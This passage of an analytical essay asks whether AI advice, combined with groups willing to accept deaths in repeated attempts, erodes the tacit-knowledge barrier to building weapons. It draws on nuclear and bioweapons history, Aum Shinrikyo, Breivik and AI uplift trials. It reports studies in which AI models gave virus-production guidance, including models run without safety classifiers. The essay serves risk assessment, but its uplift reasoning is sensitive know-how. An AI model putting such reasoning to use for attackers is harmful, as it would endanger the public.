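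Physical skills require practice, but many people learn them without a teacher. Many children teach themselves to ride a bicycle, and a parent holding the saddle mostly reduces the number of falls. Jumping a trench on a motorcycle is largely this kind of skill, so ISWAP's riders could plausibly have learned it without a teacher.

### Collective knowledge

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. A cyclist in traffic needs to know what drivers expect and which rules people actually follow, and this differs between cities. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but someone still has to judge whether a loaf is good enough by the standards of the people who make and eat bread. Collins thinks nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though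 he allows that some genius might prove him wrong.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, ask whether AI can acquire tacit knowledge. They return to a study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who criticised the field's standard detectors. The paper looked professional, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style was wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgements largely by talking to each other in closed groups, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

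In an earlier paper, *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins argued that people can acquire much of a group's understanding by immersing themselves in its language, even if they never do its practical work. He thought language models came closer to this than older AI did, but he didn't consider learning from the internet the same as growing up among people.

The argument about closed conversations is strongest for new research, which experts have not yet written much about. Collins and Thorne agree that experts write down more of a field's knowledge as the field settles. Militant groups mostly want old and familiar methods, so the argument is weaker for them. A chatbot still lacks the knowledge that exists only inside a particular group, such as whose judgement members trust on which problem.

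A person can't acquire collective knowledge by practising alone. They need to spend time with people who already belong to the group that has it, though they don't need formal lessons.

Collins stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. A novice whose attempt fails may not know whether he lacks a fact or a skill, and so whether to question the chatbot again, keep practising or look for a teacher.

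### The barrier in nuclear programmes

Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to build them (*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article about their research). The physicists who began the American wartime project expected the design work to be easy, but their laboratory at Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

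Other countries found the American bomb hard to copy. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it. Stalin made the work a top priority, but his scientists took four years to produce a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

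Missing skills don't explain all of this delay. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with the best teachers. Dennis describes a case without that problem, the second weapons laboratory that the United States opened in 1952 at Livermore, California. Its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. However, they were trying new designs instead of copying old ones, so experienced designers might have failed too.

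Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that probably wouldn't stop a programme altogether. The programme would fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The Soviet and British programmes both eventually succeeded. On this view, persistence can overcome the barrier, but both examples were run by states that could pay for years of failure. Mackenzie and Spinardi caution that their findings don't rule out a crude device built by people prepared to take short cuts.

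### The barrier in biology

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former participants in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. Her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, describes how a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan tried to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed. The plant received extensive written protocols, but its staff couldn't produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site required three more years of experiments. The plant took five years to achieve production, and its weapon differed from the original.

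These were professionals with state support, so amateurs with the same documents would presumably have done worse. But the plant was large and had ambitious goals, so the time it needed doesn't show how long a smaller project would take.

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) finds the same obstacles in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made these obstacles worse by restricting who could share knowledge with whom, much as it stopped the cells Kenney studied from passing on métis.

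Vogel's evidence comes from open science. In 2002 American virologists published an account of how they had synthesised a virus, which worried policymakers because anybody could read it. According to Vogel, other people with the written protocols and free access to the materials tried to repeat the experiment and failed. The original team had developed a feel for one part of the work that the paper didn't convey. This is better evidence for the barrier than the Soviet plant, because a lack of materials or a difficult new site can't explain the failures.

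Tacit knowledge can become less of a barrier over time. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) accept that communications technology has eroded parts of this barrier, but argue that analysts who ignore tacit knowledge get a distorted picture of the threat. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which at first required a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Later, laboratories could buy a machine to do it. Evidence that a skill was once hard to acquire therefore doesn't show that it still is. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's notes on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, makes a similar objection and expresses doubt that the barriers will survive future progress in biotechnology.

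### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to attackers and may create a false sense of security. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary by a writer at the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities, each of which people could describe in words. AI models may therefore be able to give guidance on them, so Brent and McKelvey think developers should stop presuming that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop an attacker.

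Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no formal scientific training and no teacher. Relying heavily on online sources, he completed a long and technically demanding chemical project and built a bomb that worked. According to his notes, he had to choose between alternatives, deal with practical constraints, and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong, as well as follow instructions.

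Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about producing a virus. They report that the models gave accurate guidance and conclude that such models could already help motivated users develop biological weapons. These models were much weaker than those of late 2026. But the dialogues measured the quality of the answers, not how much they would help someone produce a virus.

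Breivik's success is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can do difficult chemistry without a teacher. It also supports part of the argument about casualty-tolerant groups, because persistence and repeated correction replaced training.

The Breivik case doesn't support the rest of the argument. Breivik worked alone, so he must have learned from failures he survived, and casualty tolerance played no part. He also finished years before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, so the case can't show what AI adds. If anything, it shows that a determined person could manage without AI.

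The case is also strange evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge, because Breivik would have had much less troubleshooting to do if the written instructions had been complete. A natural reading is that the instructions left things out and he learned them through practice. Brent and McKelvey could reply that online text helped him solve those problems too, and that a chatbot could now do so faster. That reading and their reply may both be right.

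### Replies to the challenge

Brent and McKelvey chose a case in which the attacker succeeded. If 100 untrained people attempted a project like Breivik's, a case study of somebody who succeeded would read much the same whether he was the only one to succeed or one of fifty. People who give up have little reason to publish their notes, so nobody knows how many tried. Vogel similarly complains that research on technology in general too often overlooks the causes of failure.

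The historical evidence for the barrier also has a selection problem, because it comes mostly from large state programmes, which left documents and veterans whom researchers could interview. Lone individuals who quietly taught themselves a difficult skill would not appear in it.

Another reply is that Breivik's project was chemistry, while Brent and McKelvey's conclusion is about biology. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) quotes a study of Aum Shinrikyo suggesting that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, and that chemists might manage with documents. Brent and McKelvey argue that Breivik's work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. But a task can be complex without requiring much tacit knowledge. People can complete a complicated tax return from written instructions,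 but they can't learn the simpler task of riding a bicycle that way.

The line between chemistry and biology isn't sharp either. As Marris and colleagues point out, Polanyi thought all scientific research involved tacit knowledge, and Collins has found it even in the use of bread machines that come with a manual. The difference between the two sciences is a reason for caution about the Norwegian case, but the case is still relevant.

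In her Georgetown article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to definitions that reduce tacit knowledge to tips someone could write down. Teams also create communal knowledge, which no single member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team splits up. The way an organisation works can help or hinder this learning. In her view, no individual can hold all the knowledge a weapons programme needs, and a chatbot's instructions don't provide the rest.

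This objection is strong for projects that need several teams. It is weaker for the Norwegian case, because Breivik succeeded without a team. Communal knowledge therefore gives less protection when one person can do the job.

She also argues that users without expertise can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. AI may weaken the barrier considerably for people with some training and much less for complete beginners.

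Olvera's essay supports the view that bench skill still matters. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. But a reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerated, since ordinary coordination and basic training are enough for most routine handling. One reader's comment is weak evidence, but Olvera's examples don't show how common difficult tasks are relative to easy ones.

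Olvera expects general-purpose laboratory robots to take over more of this skill eventually. For now, experts have to calibrate automated systems for each new kind of work, so a novice can't use them to avoid learning from an expert.

### What practice can build

Researchers who consider tacit knowledge a serious barrier agree that people can overcome part of it through practice. Marris and colleagues say that individuals acquire the stronger forms of tacit knowledge through trial and error or something like an apprenticeship. Vogel, following Collins, likewise distinguishes "learning by doing" from "learning by example". This literature suggests that repeated attempts can replace a teacher for some kinds of knowledge, though with great difficulty.

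Practice is best at building somatic knowledge, but each learner has to acquire it personally. If a rider dies, the replacement has to start from the beginning, perhaps with advice from people who watched the first rider.

Practice can also uncover relational knowledge, although asking someone usually takes less effort. This is the kind of knowledge for which a chatbot can most easily replace a teacher and reduce the number of attempts needed. A member who finds a missing detail can tell the others or write it down, so the group can still use it if he dies.

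A group can build collective knowledge only if its members keep working together, and deaths during practice break up the teams that hold it. An assault unit that loses a third of its riders in training may be left with several men who can jump a trench but very few who are used to attacking together.

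## When repeated attempts can replace expertise

Practice can make up for vague advice only if the group can work out from each failure what to change, which is the argument's third premise. The second premise, that AI advice makes some attempts more promising, partly depends on the third, because a group that can't interpret its failures also can't tell when the advice is wrong.

A group can learn by trial and error when five conditions hold:

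1. It can see that an attempt has failed.
2. It can identify the cause.
3. Results come quickly enough to guide the next attempt.
4. It can afford many attempts.
5. Someone who saw what happened survives to make the change.

A cook who oversalts a soup meets all five conditions. He tastes the mistake at once, knows what caused it and can make another pot cheaply. A farmer who tries a new kind of seed waits months for the harvest, and if it is poor, he may not know whether to blame the seed or the weather. He could be as determined as the cook and still learn far more slowly.

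Casualty tolerance makes deadly attempts more affordable. It doesn't make failures easier to see or explain, and it can cost the group its witnesses.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if people get plenty of accurate feedback on what they do, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would develop the disease, and he was always right because his hands were infecting them. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill, so seeing more patients would not have corrected him.

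Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. If the two differ only by chance, the environment is still kind and more experience helps, but if they differ systematically, more experience may not help at all. This limits what a group can gain by accepting losses. Sending more riders makes it easier to see which technique works when luck decides many of the landings, but practising on a quiet field doesn't teach riders to jump under fire, however many of them do it.

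Deaths can also distort what a group learns. Suppose the riders who landed a jump all remember leaning back. If the riders who died leaned back too, the posture doesn't explain who survived, but a group that asks only the survivors will teach it to everyone. Onlookers can prevent this mistake if they watched the failures as closely as the successes.

Casualty tolerance helps with one problem that Hogarth and colleagues describe, the "hot stove" effect. People avoid an option that went badly at first, so they never find out that it would have worked. If a method succeeds one time in ten, a group that gives up after five fatal failures would abandon it 59% of the time. A group that accepts more losses might discover that the method works, but it would also persist longer with a method that can't work.

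Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the skill of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only when the situation offers reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. They cite a review that found expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts.

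Test pilots are the closest of these to ISWAP's riders, because their work is physical and dangerous and they soon find out whether something worked. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A commander who has seen many attempts fail may be sure he knows why the last one failed and still be wrong, and his subordinates may be afraid to disagree.

### A stunt and a laboratory

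A motorcycle jump meets most of the conditions for trial and error. Everybody present can see at once whether the rider cleared the trench, and another rider can try again the same afternoon. If the rider dies, the onlookers can still learn from the attempt. They may misidentify the cause of a failure, but there are few plausible causes, and further attempts will often expose the mistake. Most groups would be unable to accept the casualties from repeated attempts, but a group with high casualty tolerance can keep trying.

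An experiment in laboratory biology can go wrong and still produce a plausible result, and the error may go unnoticed until another laboratory gets a different result. *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* reports that five research centres got widely varying results when they measured the potency of drugs on cells, even though they used a common set of reagents. After a follow-up investigation at one centre found likely sources of error, agreement between the centres improved substantially. But the results still varied more between centres than they did among three scientists working in a single laboratory over two years.

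These professionals discovered the problem by comparing their results openly. A clandestine group would have nobody to compare with, so it might never learn that its result was wrong.

People can see that an attempt failed and still not know why. *Hidden*, a paper on what researchers leave out of their reports, describes a laboratory that kept flatworms. Whether the room had a window mattered, apparently because the worms need sunlight to make vitamin D. Someone repeating the work in a windowless room would have had little reason to suspect that the room was the problem.

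Repeated attempts may fail even with expert advice. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a team that tried to repeat a published cancer experiment but could not get its cells into the required state. The team made several attempts, obtained new materials and changed its procedure on the advice of the original scientists. It stopped because costs were rising and it could see no way to solve the problem. This is one case, presented as an example of failure, so it doesn't show how often persistence fails. But the team had advantages that an untrained group with a chatbot would lack, including help from people who had done the work before.

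In both biology and physical work, whether an environment is kind or wicked depends on the task. A biologist can check some routine steps quickly and reliably, while a repaired machine may run for months before it fails. A group could therefore learn one step of a project easily and never master the next.

### What vague advice is worth

The bread recipe described earlier leaves out three details, each with four plausible options, so a baker who can judge only the whole loaf may have to bake 64 loaves (4 × 4 × 4). If vague advice from a chatbot rules out half the options for each detail, eight combinations remain (2 × 2 × 2).

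If the baker could instead tell from each loaf which details were right, he could test all three at once. He would need at most four loaves without the advice and two with it. The same vague advice saves up to 56 loaves when feedback is poor, but only two when feedback is good.

Poor feedback also makes bad advice harder to detect. Suppose the chatbot wrongly rules out the correct option for one detail. The baker who can judge only the whole loaf will bake all eight combinations without success and still not know which advice to doubt. The baker with better feedback will know after two loaves. Such errors do occur. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* refers to recent experiments in which AI-generated laboratory instructions contained critical errors that a non-expert could not spot.

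This is a problem for the argument about casualty-tolerant groups, because a group needs feedback good enough to correct the advice, but the better the feedback, the less the group needs the advice. The argument is strongest for tasks in which a group can recognise a bad approach but would be unlikely to think of a good one.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

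1 − (1 − p)^n

In the earlier invented example, advice raised p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 5% to 10%. This doubling multiplies the chance of at least one success by only 1.62 over ten attempts and 1.08 over fifty.

Measured in percentage points, the benefit of AI advice grows from five points with one attempt to a peak of about 26 with thirteen (49% against 75%), and then shrinks. Measured as a ratio, it falls from the second attempt onwards.

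The result changes if the group had almost no chance without the advice. If the advice raises p from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts rises from 5% to 92%. The gap between the chances with and without advice keeps growing until about the seventy-eighth attempt. A group that can bear many losses therefore gains far more from this advice than one that can try only once.

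*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed. If the physical stages remain very unlikely to work, even very large AI help with the informational stages may barely raise the overall chance of success. Repetition can improve the odds at a physical stage, but it doesn't help if every attempt follows the same wrong plan.

Suppose a group chooses one approach and never changes it. Its chance of choosing a workable approach is 25% without advice and 50% with it. A workable approach succeeds on 20% of attempts, and any other approach always fails. The chance of success on the first attempt is again 5% without advice and 10% with it. After fifty attempts, nearly every group with a workable approach has succeeded, so the chances of at least one success are about 25% and 50%. The advice doubles the chance of success however many attempts the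 group makes.

| Attempts | Independent attempts, without and with advice | Almost no chance without advice | One approach throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% and 10% (ratio 2) | 0.1% and 5% (ratio 50) | 5% and 10% (ratio 2) |
| 10 | 40% and 65% (ratio 1.62) | 1% and 40% (ratio 40) | 22% and 45% (ratio 2) |
| 50 | 92% and 99% (ratio 1.08) | 5% and 92% (ratio 19) | 25% and 50% (ratio 2) |

The advice can itself cause the shared error. Suppose an advised group sticks to one approach, with the 50% chance that it is workable, while an unadvised group keeps varying its approach and has an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt. The advised group leads at first but falls behind at the thirteenth attempt. After fifty attempts, its chance of having succeeded is 50%, compared with 92% for the unadvised group. The advised group can avoid this only by recognising that the advice has failed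 and changing its approach.

Consulting the same source several times gives little protection against its mistakes. *Comparative analysis of three studies measuring fluorescence from engineered bacterial genetic constructs* describes a study in which many teams followed one protocol. The protocol's first version listed a calibration material at five times its intended concentration. The organisers caught the mistake before most teams began, and it affected only how the teams would interpret their results. But a mistake in shared instructions can lead many teams to the same wrong answer, and their agreement can look like confirmation. Commanders who ask the same chatbot the same question could be misled in the same way.

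The formula also treats a single success as enough, which suits a discovery that a group has to make only once. ISWAP, however, needed several riders who could jump. In a hundred independent attempts, at least one success is almost certain with or without the advice, but the advice raises the chance of at least eight from 13% to 79%. Advice can therefore still matter a great deal after dozens of attempts if a group needs many successes.

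If every success does harm, as in a series of attacks, doubling the chance that each attempt succeeds doubles the expected number of successes, however many attempts the group makes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore treats the number of attempts and the chance of success as separate factors. In its nine models of cyberattacks, neither factor consistently accounts for most of the increase in risk from AI.

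### What runs of failure look like

Real attempts are rarely independent. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied repeated failures among grant applicants, start-up founders and terrorist organisations. Their terrorism data cover 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations between 1970 and 2017. They counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person.

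The researchers found longer runs of failure than chance alone would produce if the odds of success were the same each time. Steady learning from each failure would make long runs even rarer, so it doesn't explain them either, even though organisations wounded more people towards the end of a run than at the start.

Organisations that never succeeded were roughly as common as those that did, and they had failed about as many times, so persistence alone did not distinguish the two groups. Those that eventually succeeded improved between their first and second attempts and made later attempts at shorter intervals, while the others did neither.

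Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which every attempt has many parts. For each part, the organisation either tries something new or reuses the best version from its last k attempts. If k is too small, the organisation keeps losing good versions and soon stops improving. Above a threshold value of k, it improves steadily, and above a slightly higher value, remembering more attempts doesn't make it improve faster.

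The model does not include deaths, but if people who witnessed a group's past attempts died, the group would have fewer attempts to learn from. Losing a few witnesses could stop its progress if it was already near the threshold. A group that kept good records of its recent attempts could lose many people and keep learning at the same rate.

The terrorism data are a rough test of this model. Many attacks aren't meant to kill, so an attack without deaths is not always a failure. Differences in skill between organisations could also produce long runs of failure, even without anything like a threshold. Yin and colleagues did find that successful and unsuccessful organisations performed about equally well on their first attempts, but the number of people wounded is a crude measure of skill.

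### Substitute or complement

Advice substitutes for losses if it lets a group reach the same result with fewer attempts. The fighter who said AI "gives you accuracy" believed it did this. In the example where advice raises p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, from 5% to 10%, the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success falls from 45 to 22.

Advice complements a group's tolerance for losses when that tolerance makes weak advice usable. In the example where advice raises p from 0.1% to 5%, the group needs 45 attempts with the advice and about 2,300 without it. No group could bear 2,300 deadly attempts, but some might bear 45. The same advice is nearly useless to a group that can try only once, because that attempt still has a 95% chance of failing.

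AI is therefore more likely to be a complement when the group lacks something it would almost never find by guessing, and a substitute when the group would eventually have found a way without it. The trench jump seems closer to a substitute, since people learned to jump motorcycles long before chatbots existed.

Researchers could test whether advice and repeated attempts are complements or substitutes by varying both on a harmless task. They are complements over that range if advice raises the success rate by more percentage points for people who get ten attempts than for people who get one, and substitutes if it raises it by fewer. A trial that allows unlimited attempts, as one laboratory trial did, could provide similar evidence if the researchers report success after each attempt. However, people who know they can try again may be less careful the first time, so their first-attempt results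 may not match those of people who get only one chance.

Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluations measure recovery from failure separately from planning and physical execution. Separate measurements would show whether AI helps people learn from a failed attempt or only improves their first attempt.

If AI is a substitute, armed groups that adopt it should lose fewer members while learning the same tasks. If it is a complement, they should begin to succeed at tasks they had tried and abandoned, and they might lose more members than before because they now have a reason to keep going. The trench episode fits either account, since nobody has described ISWAP practising the jump before it consulted AI.

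### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what money and persistence could achieve without AI. It began as a yoga studio in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. That year it released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. It had also tried repeatedly to use biological weapons, apparently without harming anyone.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) investigated both programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were in prison. Their evidence has some of the same weaknesses as Juelich's, because the former leaders were recalling events from more than a decade earlier.

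Aum Shinrikyo had many of the advantages a persistent group would want. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, writes that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons. One senior member was a medical doctor, and the head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Repeated accidents in the chemical and biological programmes did not deter the cult, according to the summary of the CNAS report reprinted in Wittes's *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). But the summary mentions no deaths from these accidents, so Aum is a better test of persistence than of willingness to lose members.

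In biology, the cult's leaders had signs of failure but did not act on them. Early tests of one product showed no effect, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. The cult still used it in attacks. Later, the cult again moved to large-scale production without evidence that the earlier stages had worked.

It was clear that these attempts had failed, but not why. Even after the interviews, Bleek could not say for certain what had gone wrong. He thought the programme had so many problems that fixing one would probably have left enough others to make it fail. In that situation, a group that can judge only the final result sees no improvement when it corrects a real mistake, and may conclude that the correction was useless.

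The cult's structure made learning harder. Leaders did most of the important work themselves, which protected the secret but limited the skills available. The hierarchy got the programmes started and funded, but it gave decisions to people who were poorly placed to judge the work. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), those leaders often exaggerated their progress to please the founder, Shoko Asahara. He could therefore receive misleading reports even when the original feedback was accurate.

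The failures also led Asahara to conclude that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their efforts on it.

Fear of the police also interrupted the work. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. It didn't revive the biological programme until 1992. Danzig and colleagues call police pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", yet even the occasional threat of action seriously disrupted its work.

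The cult's chemical programme went better than its biological one. Danzig said that appropriately trained people could follow a familiar recipe in chemistry, while biology required a "hands-on feel". Fox News quotes a rule of thumb from the report that chemists need weeks and biologists need months. A programme that needs less time for each attempt can make more attempts before the next interruption. The cult's chemical programme was still only a partial success, because the cult never learned to use its weapons precisely.

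This contrast fits the distinction between kind and wicked environments but doesn't prove that the distinction explains the outcome. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses, while the cult was trying to work with bacteria. A better-qualified biologist might have got further in the same organisation.

A chatbot could have given the cult's leaders some expertise without their having to let outsiders into the secret. But it could not have made subordinates report honestly, and leaders who ignored a failed test might have ignored a chatbot's warning too.

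Danzig compared such groups' repeated attempts to Russian roulette, in which a player may pull the trigger on several empty chambers before reaching a loaded one. The comparison fits the cult's work in chemistry, where each attempt had some chance of success. In biology, every attempt may have been bound to fail until the cult corrected its underlying mistakes. Advice that corrected them would have made the cult's persistence more useful.

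Danzig and colleagues studied a cult that eventually succeeded, and they read its failures as a warning because failures preceded or accompanied its successes. But Yin and colleagues examined a larger set of organisations, many of which failed just as often and never succeeded. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide to how close a group is to succeeding. A better guide is whether its later attempts improve on its earlier ones.

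## What uplift trials have measured

Uplift trials can measure how much AI advice helps people, at least with harmless tasks. Aum Shinrikyo made its repeated attempts without AI, so its history can't show how much such advice would have helped. In the largest laboratory trial so far, participants could also make repeated attempts, with no limit on failures.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading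 AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. The trial's results are therefore closer to what the models could contribute than to what an ordinary user would get. For example, when a classifier catches a biology request to Anthropic's Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

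The researchers gave participants five harmless tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus, and told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone, with email and messaging blocked, and could read online forums but not post questions. They could attempt each task as many times as they wanted within the eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

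The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. The researchers chose the trial's size expecting about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish. Only nine people did, so chance could easily hide a real effect. The results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter as likely to finish as the internet group to 2.6 times as likely. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial rules out a jump to 40% completion with these models, but not a doubling of a very low rate.

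AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), even with a test designed to detect only a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. But excluding people who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher risk of a chance finding. The benefit is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

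Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also reduce the chance of success, but they estimated a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight than a planned one.

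The AI group also got further through the work. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except the final step of one task. People who get further might finish more often if they had more time, but the trial was too short to test this.

### What the attempts show

The trial is unusually relevant to casualty tolerance because participants lost only time when an attempt failed, which removed the problem that casualty tolerance is supposed to solve. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded and, among those who did, the median number of attempts they needed.

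| Task | Succeeded without AI | Succeeded with AI | Attempts without AI | Attempts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

On the two easier tasks, participants with AI typically failed fewer times before succeeding. The spread in the number of attempts also narrowed, from 9 to 4 for liquid handling and from 6 to 3 for cell culture, which suggests that AI mostly helped people who would otherwise have needed many tries. The medians may understate the reduction for cell culture, because more people succeeded with AI and the additional ones were probably weaker participants who needed more attempts than average.

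On the three harder tasks, by contrast, more than 80% of each group never succeeded, and the few people who did typically succeeded on their second attempt, whether or not they had AI. Being able to retry without penalty was not enough, because many participants seem to have got stuck before they could make a serious attempt. They first had to work out an approach and identify the right materials. A willingness to lose members would not have helped a group here, since nobody was holding back for fear of the consequences.

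Participants also had only eight weeks to make their "unlimited" attempts, and some attempts took days. The RNA task did not open until the twenty-third session. With another six months, participants might have made many more attempts and succeeded more often.

Participants got better feedback than most clandestine groups could expect. In the DNA task, for example, they could send samples for testing every day and get results within 24 hours. They knew when they had failed, but most still couldn't fix the problem in time, which fits the earlier distinction between seeing a failure and knowing its cause.

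In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Someone practising a dangerous task could be worse off starting sooner with the wrong plan than starting late.

The attempt counts don't apply directly to practice in which failures kill the people practicing. A participant who needed eight attempts at liquid handling could learn from their own seven failures. Deadly practice would probably take more attempts per success, because replacements would have to relearn the physical skills.

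The fall in attempts suggests that advice and persistence partly substitute for each other here. But if AI only saved time, the internet group should eventually have caught up, and there is no sign of that in cell culture. Over 53 days of follow-up, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, which is equivalent to an average lead of about 11 percentage points (6 ÷ 53). Their lead at the end was larger, at 13.5 points. A longer trial might have shown the gap closing. The share of people who had succeeded after each attempt would be a more direct test, but the published results don't give it.

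### Two attempts at Los Alamos

The pilot study at Los Alamos was much smaller, but it reported first and second attempts separately. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five people internet access and another five internet access plus ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The procedure took about three days. One of the five people without AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with three of the five with AI.

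Everyone who had failed could then try again. One more person succeeded in each group, which should bring the totals to two without AI and four with it, but the paper reports three successes without AI. It is therefore unclear whether the advantage from AI shrank with practice. The gap after the second attempt stayed at 40 percentage points if two people succeeded without AI, but halved to 20 if three did.

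Ten participants are too few for either figure to be conclusive. An expert also helped people who got stuck, so their second attempts combined practice with coaching. The researchers think studies of this kind are more useful for observing how AI helps than for testing whether it does. They observed, for example, that participants found the model's answers so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

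### Questions on a computer

Trials in which people only answer questions have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of difficult biology problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. For four of the sets, the researchers had results from experts who used only the internet. Novices with AI beat these experts on three of the four.

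The participants used models of much the same generation as those in the Cambridge laboratory, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is not mainly due to better AI. The two numbers measure different things, and a ratio can look large when the people without help do very badly. Still, it makes sense that the effect was greater when the task was only to give an answer, because a person can finish that task by copying a correct answer from a chatbot into a form, while a person in a laboratory still has to do the lab work.

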